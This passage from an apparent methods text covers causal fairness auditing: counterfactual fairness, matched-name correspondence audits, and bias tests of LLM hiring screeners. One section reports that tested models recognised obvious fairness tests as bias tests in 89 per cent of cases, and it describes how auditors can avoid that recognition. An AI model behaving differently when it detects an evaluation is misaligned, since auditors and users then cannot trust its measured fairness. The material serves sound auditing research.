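for every decision y, every profile x and every other value t′ that the attribute can take. Both sides concern the same people, those who actually have attribute t and profile x. The requirement is about probabilities, so a program that makes random choices can meet it. A complainant also knows something the formula leaves out, that the company rejected her, and she can use that as evidence.

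### Three steps for one applicant

Pearl's method for computing such a counterfactual has three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. The analyst infers the person's background terms from the file, changes the attribute, and recomputes everything downstream. With De Lara's linear hiring equations, taking α = 2 and β = 1, this is simple arithmetic:

```
X = 2T + U_X        experience in years
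Y = X + T + U_Y     score
```

T is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Suppose a woman has three years' experience and a score of 4, and the company interviews everyone who scores at least 6.

1. Infer the background terms. Her experience gives U_X = 3, and her score gives U_Y = 4 − 3 = 1.
2. Change the attribute. Set T = 1 and leave both background terms alone.
3. Recompute. Her experience becomes 2 + 3 = 5 years, and her score becomes 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

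By this calculation, she would have got an interview as a man. If the analyst also holds her experience at three years, the last step gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and she misses the interview whether she is a woman or a man.

The 7 is what she would have scored if she had lived and worked as a man up to the day she applied. The 5 is what the company would have given a man with her three years. Counterfactual fairness compares her actual score with the 7, so this scoring fails by three points. The company's treatment of her gender accounts for one of those points, and her earlier career accounts for the other two. A claim of disparate treatment compares her score with the 5, which would show that the company marked her down, but not that this cost her the interview. Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, prefer a definition that gives the 5. In their version, a change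 of gender may change an applicant's first name but not her education, because education affects how well she would do the job.

The simplest way to build a counterfactually fair system is to use only information that the attribute does not affect, which can include estimates of the background terms. Leaving out the attribute is not enough, as Kusner and colleagues show with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by color overcharges them. If the insurer adds race to a linear regression, the overcharge disappears, because color then counts only as a sign of aggressive driving.

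Kusner and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students from their college grades and entrance-exam scores. They assumed that race and sex affect both predictors. In one version, they regressed each predictor on race and sex and used only the residuals to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that omitted race and sex and 0.873 for one that included them.

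An employer who did the same with experience would score applicants by X − 2T, which equals U_X. This exactly makes up for the experience women were denied. The rule is counterfactually fair under these equations, but a man with three years' experience scores two points less than a woman with three. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence because the man and the woman have different background terms. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests by race or sex, so the remedy may be unlawful in hiring.

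### Two models that no data can tell apart

The three steps give a definite answer only because the analyst assumed the equations. Suppose the company shortlists everyone who passes a skills test, with Y = 1 for a pass and Y = 0 for a fail. For each applicant, a fair coin flip sets U to 1 or 0. In one model, Y = U for everyone. In the other, Y = U for women and Y = 1 − U for men.

| | Result as a woman | Result as a man |
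|---|---|---|
| Y = U for everyone, U = 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Y = U for everyone, U = 0 | Fail | Fail |
| Y = 1 − U for men, U = 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Y = 1 − U for men, U = 0 | Fail | Pass |

Half the women and half the men pass in either model. If a randomized trial could somehow assign people's gender, it would find the same pass rates. Yet a woman who failed would certainly have failed as a man in the first model, where nobody's result depends on gender, and certainly have passed in the second, where everybody's does. Shortlisting by this test is therefore counterfactually fair in the first model and unfair to every applicant in the second, and no amount of data would let the auditor determine which model is right.

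A complete reversal is far-fetched, but something similar could happen if one recruiter favored men, another favored women, and each handled half the files. For this reason, Kusner and colleagues consider a zero average effect too weak a requirement. The auditor could detect the recruiters' opposing preferences by recording who read each file, but in the coin example there is nothing further to record.

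De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, builds the same kind of pair for a continuous outcome, using the dose of a drug. The construction also works on the hiring equations. Suppose the term U_Y is symmetric around zero and is subtracted for men, so that a man's score is X + 1 − U_Y. The records and the result of every possible trial stay the same, but the answers for the woman who scored 4 change completely.

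| | Her score as a man, experience responds | Her score as a man, experience fixed |
|---|---|---|
| U_Y works the same way for everyone | 7 | 5 |
| U_Y works in reverse for men | 5 | 3 |

If her experience is held fixed, being a man would raise her score by one point under the first set of equations and lower it by one point under the second, even though the average effect is plus one point under both. If her experience can change in response, she would get the interview only under the first set.

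The original equations contain a strong assumption. Because U_Y is an additive term, a woman who outscores 80 per cent of women with her experience would, as a man, also outscore 80 per cent of men with the same experience. De Lara calls this rank preservation and regards it as the analyst's choice, since no trial can confirm it. He proposes that analysts state it separately from the testable part of the model, so that readers can replace either one without changing the other. Rank preservation is often a sensible default, but auditors who rely on it should say so in their report.

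### What each framework offers a complainant

When a system rejects a woman, researchers in Rubin's tradition treat the result she would have had if she were a man as missing data, and they report an average for people like her. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, remark that observing that result would require going back in time and changing her sex. In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid called many individual counterfactuals "metaphysical" and urged his colleagues to do without them.

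Because of this caution, a complainant can lose her case. In version 2 of the invented company, the screener shortlists 10 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men among applicants with less than five years' experience, and sex does not affect experience. Of every 100 such women, 90 are rejected, and at most 20 of those 90 would have been shortlisted as men. The chance that any one of the 90 was rejected because of her sex is therefore at most 20 in 90, or 22 per cent. If a civil court asks each of them to prove that she would more likely than not have been shortlisted as a man, all 90 lose, even though the screener shortlists ten fewer women in every hundred than it would if they were men. The average is much more useful in a collective claim, but De Lara notes that French law recognizes fairness only at the level of the individual.

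Researchers in Pearl's tradition can tell her that she herself would have scored 7 and got the interview. But Karvanen and colleagues point out that the three steps require every equation and the distribution of every background term. The employer's expert can reply with the reversed equations, under which she would have scored 5 and got no interview. A judge might well reject those as contrived, but would be relying on a sense of what is plausible, because the records fit both sets of equations.

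Karvanen and colleagues suggest testing a system under several reasonable causal models and treating a failure under any of them as a sign that it is not fair in general. This favors complainants, since an inventive expert can find some model in which almost any system fails, and the parties must then argue over which models are reasonable. Another option is to report the range of answers that fit the data, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does for the COMPAS risk scores.

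Assumed equations can also disadvantage the people they are meant to help. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about law-school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Anyone who gets good enough grades to apply despite this is probably exceptional. But an analyst who fits the equations only to applicants will conclude that a typical disabled applicant would still have been typical without the disability. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replies that the analyst can add the assumption that nobody would do worse without the disability. A fair predictor would then rank a disabled applicant at least as high as a non-disabled one with the same grades. This answers part of the objection, but working out how much higher the disabled applicant should rank requires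 information about people who never applied.

Employers can also object that even if everyone accepts the 7, the woman they would be hiring has three years' experience, not five. Silva takes this more seriously than the technical complaints, because the obstacles that held an applicant back may continue after admission or hiring. He suggests that institutions share the burden of failure, for example by making it easy for students to transfer to another program, but an auditor can't settle who should bear that risk.

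### The comparison with demographic parity

A decision rule satisfies demographic parity if it produces the same distribution of decisions in every group, such as equal shortlisting rates for men and women. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to this much simpler requirement. If they are right, an auditor could compare decision rates across groups without using a causal model.

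Half of their argument is sound. Suppose that men and women have the same distribution of background terms and that nothing confounds gender with the other variables. Then the women, had they been men, would have received favorable decisions at the same rate as the men do. A counterfactually fair rule gives each woman the decision she would have received as a man, so the two groups' actual rates must be equal.

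Under those assumptions, unequal rates therefore prove that a rule is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives this result for graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university fails this test on the overall admission rates of its six largest departments, even though the direct effect was close to zero with the women's choices of department held fixed. Anyone who thinks that the choice of department excuses the gap needs a path-specific requirement, which the equivalence does not cover.

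Rosenblatt and Witter also claim that a trivial modification can make any rule with equal rates counterfactually fair. They define the applicant's background term as the rule's own output. Background terms stay fixed by definition, so changing the attribute cannot then change the output. They acknowledge that this works only if they are free to choose the causal model.

Silva replies that naming a program's output a background term doesn't make it a cause of anything in the applicant's life. The coin models already provide a counterexample, because both have equal pass rates but only one is counterfactually fair. Silva also gives an example closer to real practice, in which a company scores applicants by how many standard deviations they are above or below the average for their own gender. Men and women then have the same distribution of scores. A woman one standard deviation above the women's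 average scores 1. If people's potential results as women and as men follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, her expected score as a man is ρ. That expected score is 1 if everyone keeps their rank, 0 if the two results are unrelated, and −1 if ranks reverse. The company's records contain no information about ρ.

Silva is right about the logic, and he also shows where equal rates and counterfactual fairness coincide. An equation such as X = 2T + U_X uses the same background term for both genders, so ρ is 1, and scoring people by their standing within their own group is counterfactually fair. Equal rates imply counterfactual fairness here because the equation adds the missing assumption that ρ is 1.

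Many applications make that assumption, including one of the law-school models, so Rosenblatt and Witter's paper has some practical relevance. On the law-school data and two other datasets, they report that two simple methods that keep people's order within each group were fairer and more accurate than three published algorithms for counterfactual fairness. Silva disputes the comparison, partly because one of the three merely omitted the protected attributes, an approach Kusner and colleagues had explicitly rejected. The result still gives auditors good reason to ask any vendor advertising a counterfactually fair system which assumption about individuals the system adds to equal rates.

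### Alternatives to changing the attribute

Some researchers have looked for individual counterfactuals that do not require intervening on race or sex. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) leave every equation unchanged and attribute a different outcome to different background terms, whereas an ordinary do-intervention keeps the background terms and overrides an equation.

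In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) apply this to discrimination by holding the protected attribute fixed and asking what else would have to be different for the person to get another result. In their hiring example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority group, and half the people in each group are qualified. Every minority applicant with an offer is therefore qualified, compared with half of the majority applicants with offers. This difference reveals the discrimination without requiring anyone to imagine the applicant as a different race, so the method avoids the objection that race cannot change while the rest of a person stays the same.

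For the woman who scored 4, the analyst keeps T = 0 and U_Y = 1 and looks for what would raise her score to 6. She needs five years' experience, while a man with the same U_Y needs four, because the company adds a point for men. The analyst could also measure what she needs in U_X, which De Lara reads as merit or effort. She then needs 5 and a man needs 2, because men also gain two years of experience from being men. The gap in experience matches the direct effect and the gap in U_X matches the total effect, so choosing between them means deciding what counts as an applicant's own effort.

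Bynum and colleagues faced this choice in simulated hiring data, where age was the protected attribute. When circumstances tied to age affected one of the qualifications, no predictor, not even a random one, gave individuals equal opportunity by their measure. Predictors could pass only if the researchers stopped counting that qualification as part of a person's opportunities, which they treat as a moral decision. The analyst also has to specify how much the background terms may change. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes this as a distribution that controls how closely the altered terms resemble the real ones. In a US court, a backtracking analysis does not answer the but-for question, because it never changes the attribute.

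Transport-based counterfactuals also address what would have happened if a person's attribute were different, but without structural equations. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) pair the whole distribution of women with the whole distribution of men. They favor the pairing that changes people's features the least in total, which they find using optimal transport. In a dataset of 260 women and 247 men, they consider Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. Changing only his recorded sex would produce a very unusual woman. The transport method instead pairs him with a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, who is roughly as tall and heavy for a woman as Bob is for a man.

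If the linear hiring equations are true, the men's distribution is the women's moved up by two years and three points. Optimal transport then pairs the woman who has three years and a score of 4 with a man who has five years and a score of 7. This is the same answer the three steps gave, but the analyst didn't have to write any equations. De Lara and colleagues prove that the two methods agree exactly for linear models with added background terms, provided nothing confounds the attribute with the other variables. Optimal transport can also be more realistic than a badly fitting model. On the law-school data, the additive equations gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. Pairing them with real students' grades avoids this. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) is one recent extension of the approach.

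The proviso about confounding matters in hiring. If the men have more experience only because they are older, the woman would not have had more experience as a man, but optimal transport still pairs her with a man who has five years. The method also resolves the coin example by convention. Pairing a pass with a pass requires no movement, so optimal transport always selects the model in which gender makes no difference, even when that model is false.

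De Lara and colleagues also warn that for any yes-or-no rule that satisfies demographic parity, some pairing exists under which the rule counts as counterfactually fair. A company with equal shortlisting rates could search for such a pairing after seeing its decisions and publish the result, while still discriminating against individuals. An auditor who uses the method should therefore choose the pairing rule, and write down why, before seeing who was shortlisted.

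## Running experiments on the decision system

An auditor can often resubmit a woman's application under a man's name, although nobody can observe the career she would have had as a man. Economists tested employers in much the same way long before anyone tested software. In a correspondence audit, researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute, usually the name, and count the replies.

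### Tests of employers

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, each randomly assigned a name that sounded White or African American. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, it took about 10 résumés with White-sounding names to get one callback and about 15 with African-American-sounding names.

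Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Each company received hundreds of applications, so the researchers could also estimate a gap for each one. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies, and the researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. They found no clear average gap between men and women, but the gap varied widely across companies, so some employers evidently favored men and others women.

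In Rubin's framework, assigning names at random makes the name independent of the potential outcomes, so ignorability holds without conditioning on covariates. Overlap holds too, because any résumé can carry either name. The simple difference in callback rates then estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. In Pearl's framework, the coin toss replaces the equation for the name. This deletes the arrow from sex to name, and with it the back-door path through experience, so P(Y = 1 | A = a) equals P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)). Randomization does not guarantee consistency or rule out interference between applications, and most of the failures described below come from inconsistency or interference.

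The experiment measures the effect of a signal, such as a name, on one decision. It leaves out whatever happened before the application, as well as the interview and the job offer. Whether a name can stand for race is a separate question. Since an employer normally judges each résumé only once, the experiment yields only average effects.

### Running the same file twice

Software that keeps no memory and gives fixed answers removes this last limit, because an auditor can submit the same file under both names.

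Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs, invented four candidates for each, and gave every candidate one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name. The models read one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a telephone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave these answers:

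| | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes under the White name only | 953 | 4.0% |
| Yes under the Black name only | 443 | 1.8% |
| Same answer under both names | 22,628 | 94.2% |
| Total | 24,024 | 100% |

The average gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 points, almost exactly what Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. But the answer changed with the name in 5.8 per cent of pairs. If the researchers had submitted each candidate only once, they would have seen success rates of about 92 and 90 per cent, which are consistent with the name changing the answer for anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent of candidates.

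The gap looks small in success rates but large in rejection rates. The Black candidates' success rate is 98 per cent of the White candidates', which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But a Black name raises the rejection rate from about 8 to about 10 per cent, an increase of roughly a quarter.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with identical answers. If the name made no difference on average, each remaining pair would be equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses one expects 698 heads, give or take about 19, so 953 is far outside the range of chance. With b for the pairs that favored the White name and c for those that favored the Black name, the test statistic is

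χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 185.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The four candidates for each posting are not independent, so the researchers also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

None of the 13 later models, released between March 2024 and April 2026, significantly favored White names. Seven favored Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, significant at the 1 per cent level. Two more favored Black names by 0.4 points, which was not significant after correcting for 14 tests, and four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. That is plausible, but their study included only one model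 from 2023.

The average gap and the share of changed answers can rank models quite differently.

| Model | White name only | Black name only | Average gap | Answer changed | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% | 185.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% | 143.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% | 46.8 |
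| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini comfortably passes McNemar's test, even though its answer changed in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo's did. If the names caused those changes, the model treated 1,775 candidates differently, and the effects canceled out in the average. But its answers may also have varied for reasons unrelated to the names. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as fixed, but they did not check this by running identical files twice.

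### An audit that found no gap

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models and found no demographic effect that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They studied hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 profiles in each field and 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applications at a time. The study planned 36 tests, with four group comparisons for each combination of field and format. In hiring, the yes-or-no gap between Black and White applicants was −0.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

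That interval is narrow, so too few requests can't be the explanation. The small number of profiles matters more. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only for a borderline candidate, and a set of 12 may contain hardly any. The margin of error is so small for 2,400 answers that nearly every profile must have received the same answer whatever the name. Gao and colleagues had thousands of candidates and postings, and therefore many more borderline cases. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate is precise for their 12 profiles, but not for applicants in general.

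The two studies also tested different models, except for Qwen3.5-397B, which favored Black names by one point in the larger set of candidates. The response format also matters because a rating can show a small preference that would not change a yes to a no. Vohra and Ravikiran's models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, which was just significant before correction. Gao and colleagues found a preference in the same direction in most recent models, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

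A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 places, they recovered an estimate of 0.48, but they couldn't distinguish planted effects of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They ranked another 12,000 hiring applications and ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. They could not rule out penalties of that size in lending or triage.

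Position in the list mattered about as much as demographics. Being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference was within the margin of error.

The models also recognized the more obvious tests. In one arm, four applications were identical except for names that signaled different races, and the models ranked them equally every time. When the researchers later showed the models the request and asked what it was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of cases. The ties are weak evidence of a hidden preference, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The share described as fairness tests fell to 2 per cent when the applications varied in quality, and to zero for single applications. Multiple-choice questions produced much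 higher figures, even for lists with no demographic contrast, probably because the questions themselves prompted the answer. An auditor who wants to avoid recognition should therefore submit applications one at a time or vary their quality.

### Names, lists and artificial files

Names that signal class as well as race or sex threaten consistency, because the result can then change from one name to another within the same group. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their study, but that finding may not hold for other names or for software.

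In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of a White man called Todd Walsh. An auditor who used only Greg Baker would have seen a penalty for White men that was mostly specific to that name. Using many names per group and reporting results for each name guards against this.

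An audit's conclusions can change with the cue used to signal race or sex. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names with explicit labels, dialect and earlier conversation. The result from a single cue differed in direction from the majority in 32 per cent of comparisons for race and 23 per cent for sex, though this was rare for names.

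When an experiment changes several cues at once, it is hard to tell which of them caused a gap in outcomes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés by changing names, titles, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models tested estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. The researchers then varied the name line and the descriptions separately on 300 résumés. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An employer might defend paying more for decisiveness, so the auditor needs to separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the name line.

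Ranking applications side by side causes interference. In a list of four applications, each with one of two possible names, the first applicant has 16 potential outcomes instead of two, because the other three names may affect her rank. Comparisons also exaggerate small preferences. A program that scores men's names 0.1 points higher on a 100-point scale would choose the man from every pair of otherwise identical applications, but the difference would hardly change who clears a cut-off of 60.

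The order of the résumés is a related problem. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that it significantly changed which of two résumés a model chose, while names had little or no effect. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to run each comparison twice with the positions swapped and average the results. This balances the order but doesn't remove the interference. If the employer's system actually ranks applicants, the auditor should take a real list, change one name, keep the input order and the other applications the same, and record everyone whose rank changes.

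Tests on artificial files can miss a gap that would appear in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models that showed little bias on simple files when instructed not to discriminate. When they added company details and descriptions of company culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. Part of the reason may be that when a model accepts or rejects nearly everyone in the simple test, the name on a file can affect few decisions.

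The direction of a gap can also depend on context. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models score candidates with explicit racial labels. Job postings that emphasized cultural fit and a polished style lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The small models and explicit labels may explain why these results differ from those of the name experiments. Either way, the auditor should use the employer's own postings and instructions.

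She should also use real applications if she can. For the complaint against the invented company, she would take the 2,000 women's applications, replace the names with men's, and rerun the version of the screener that made the original decisions. In version 1, 400 would still be shortlisted. In version 2, the number would rise to 600, because 40 per cent of the 1,000 experienced women and 20 per cent of the others would be shortlisted. She can use the increase of 200 in version 2 to answer the question about the women who actually applied, provided that the screener uses no other sign of sex in the files.

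### Averaging the randomness or holding it fixed

A language model usually picks its words at random, using probabilities it computes, so its answer may change even when the name does not. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the same 16 medical cases repeatedly through six models at their default settings. Depending on the model, between 2.5 and 23.7 per cent of paired runs gave different answers. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated these differences in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. Another model, accessed through an online service, still gave different answers in 2.3 per cent of comparisons.

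Such noise makes the share of changed answers a poor measure of discrimination. Let p₁ and p₀ be the chances that a file gets a yes under each of two names. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected share of changed answers = average rerun disagreement + (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose a file has a 40 per cent chance of a favourable decision under a woman's name and a 50 per cent chance under a man's. If the file is run twice under the woman's name, the two decisions differ 48 per cent of the time. If it is run twice under the man's name, they differ 50 per cent of the time, so the average for repeated runs under the same name is 49 per cent. If it is run once under each name, the decisions differ 50 per cent of the time, so the ten-point effect of the name raises the rate of differing decisions by only one point.

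If changing the name alters no more answers than rerunning the same file does, the auditor still has not shown that the system is fair. McNemar's test is more useful because it compares the number of changes in each direction, and it remains valid with one run per name as long as the files are independent. For GPT-3.5-turbo, noise could have inflated the 5.8 per cent of changed answers, but it would not create an average gap of 2.12 points. For GPT-5.4-mini, noise could account for all 1,775 changed answers.

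One solution is to run each file many times under each name and compare the shares of yes answers. Each potential outcome is then a probability, and the effect for one file is the difference between them, p₁ − p₀. This shows how much the name changed a complainant's chances, but not whether it changed the particular decision she received. An auditor could instead take the majority vote over several runs. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, voting over five runs removed 39 per cent of the disagreement, but this tests a system that votes, while the employer may use a single run.

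The alternative is to hold the randomness fixed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) rewrites a language model as a set of structural equations. The method adds a random number to each possible next word's score and selects the word with the highest total. It can work backward from an existing text to random numbers that could have produced it, then reuse them after an intervention. These are Pearl's three steps for an individual counterfactual. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing and cites work by Chatzi and colleagues that uses the same idea to study bias in language models.

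Whether the two runs for each applicant use the same random number affects how many individuals appear to gain or lose. Suppose that each of 100 applicants has a 60 per cent chance of approval under a man's name and a 50 per cent chance under a woman's. If the runs are independent, about 30 applicants are approved only under the man's name and about 20 only under the woman's. Now suppose the program approves an applicant whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the applicant's chance. If both runs use the same number, about 10 applicants are approved only under the man's name and none only under the woman's. The average gap is ten percentage points in both cases.

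No data could determine how an applicant's potential results as a man and as a woman are paired, but a program's code can. To recover the pairing, the auditor needs the vendor's actual sampling method and the original random draw. If she substitutes another method with the same probabilities, the answers for individual applicants depend partly on her choice, much as they did with rank preservation.

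Many services let users set a seed, the number that starts the random sequence, but this doesn't always hold the randomness fixed. Young and Matthews compared answers for patients with different identities, using the same seed and different seeds. Sharing a seed reduced the number of changed answers for about half of the model configurations that accepted one. It made little difference for configurations that generated long reasoning before answering, perhaps because the same random numbers soon apply to different text. Across 1,386 comparisons between patients, they found no difference that remained significant after correction across the whole study. An auditor who plans to rely on seeds should first submit the same file with the same seed several times to check whether the answers match.

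### Which counterfactuals an experiment can produce

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Counterfactual Realizability* that controlled experiments can answer some of the questions about imagining (counterfactuals) in Pearl's hierarchy, as well as questions about doing (interventions). They call a counterfactual distribution realizable if an experimenter could physically draw samples from it. A distribution may be realizable even though ordinary experimental data don't identify it.

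The key step is counterfactual randomization, which changes a variable only in the input to one mechanism. In one example, auditors suspect that speeding-ticket software penalizes certain car colors. Assigning cars to drivers at random would mix the software's response to color with any effect of color on speed, because a car's color may change how other people on the road behave. The auditors instead recolor the car in the recorded footage, so the software judges a red car that moves exactly as the blue one did.

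Putting a man's name on a woman's real application works the same way. The auditor observes the mixed outcome Y(1, W(0)) directly, without the cross-world assumption needed to calculate it from records.

Raghavan and Bareinboim also show that, even with every possible edit available, an experiment can't sample a set of outcomes if those outcomes, or anything upstream of them, require the same variable under two different settings. An experiment therefore can't measure the effect of sex that runs through experience but bypasses the skills test.

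Suppose a college uses one model for admissions and another for scholarships, and both read the same CV. The rule allows an auditor to give the CV a Black name for one model and a White name for the other, then observe the two decisions together. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 pairs of models trained to meet fairness measures from ordinary experiments, which give both models the same name. Nearly half still showed a disparity above 5 per cent on a measure that used different names. Pairs trained directly on that measure almost always passed.

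All of this assumes that a unit can go through each mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive Holland's fundamental problem from this assumption. A program violates the assumption if it always gives the same output for the same input and keeps no memory of earlier runs. If the program's output depends on a random draw, a rerun counts as a new unit unless the auditor can also repeat the draw.

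Greiner and Rubin's approach leads to the same edits but supports a different claim. They define the treatment as the decider's perception, so an auditor reports the effect of the sex that the screener perceived. Raghavan and Bareinboim keep sex itself as the cause and treat the name as the channel through which the screener learns it. Under their approach, an auditor can report a direct effect of sex, but only if the name fully reveals sex and nothing else in the file does. A women's college on the résumé violates that condition, but it only weakens the treatment in Greiner and Rubin's approach.

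Keita and colleagues tried to measure perception in language models by asking four of them to identify the group that each profile suggested. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98 per cent of the time. They identified only 8 per cent of the White versions, and for most of the rest they answered that they couldn't tell. An auditor who compares Black with White names may therefore be comparing a clear signal of race with no signal. This check is limited because a model's answer to a direct question about race need not match what influences its salary estimate.

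## Judging decisions by what they prevent or cause

In the audits described so far, the decision was the outcome, and the treatment was a name, a perception or the protected attribute itself. Potential outcomes can also be used with the decision as the treatment. Let D = 1 if a judge detains an arrested person before trial and D = 0 if the judge releases them, and let Y = 1 if the person commits a new crime before the case ends. Y(1) is whether the person would commit a new crime if detained, and Y(0) is whether they would if released. The auditor asks whether the judge treated people alike when the decision would have affected them alike. This treatment satisfies Holland's rule, because the auditor doesn't have to imagine changing anyone's race or sex.

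### Outcomes that appear only after release

A judge who detains someone wants to prevent what that person would do if released, which is Y(0). The records contain Y(0) only for people the judge released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Employers have the same problem, since they never learn how rejected applicants would have done the job.

Suppose a risk score rates 500 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups as high-risk and the rest as low-risk. In both groups, 40 per cent of the high-risk people and 10 per cent of the low-risk people would commit a new crime if released. The judge releases all the low-risk people, but releases 80 per cent of the high-risk people in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. The false positive rate is the share rated high-risk among people who would commit no new crime if released.

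| People who would commit no crime if released | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 300 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk and released | 240 | 60 |
| Rated low-risk, all released | 450 | 450 |
| True false positive rate | 300 of 750 (40%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| Rate among released people | 240 of 690 (35%) | 60 of 510 (12%) |

The score treats the two groups identically, but the judge's harshness has kept most of the second group's false positives out of the data. An auditor who relied on the records would therefore report that the score produces far fewer false positives in the second group.

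Counting detained people who committed no crime as errors creates a different problem. When detention prevents a crime, the detained person's record looks the same as that of someone who would have committed no crime if released. If a judge detained only people who were about to commit crimes, and prevented all of those crimes, every detention would count as an error.

### Comparing people whom detention would affect alike

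Amanda Coston, Alan Mishler and colleagues proposed a criterion in 2020 that replaces the recorded outcome with Y(0). They called it counterfactual equalized odds:

P(D = 1 | Y(0), group) = P(D = 1 | Y(0))

The judge must detain the same share of each group among people who would commit a crime if released, and likewise among people who would not. Mishler and two of the same colleagues later worked on adjusting the output of existing risk tools to meet this criterion.

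Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use both potential outcomes. These define four principal strata, and a decision-maker satisfies principal fairness if the detention rate within each stratum is the same for every group:

P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), group) = P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0))

Their numerical example has 500 people in each group.

| Principal stratum | Crime if detained | Crime if released | Group A detained | Group B detained |
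|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | No | Yes | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | Yes | No | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
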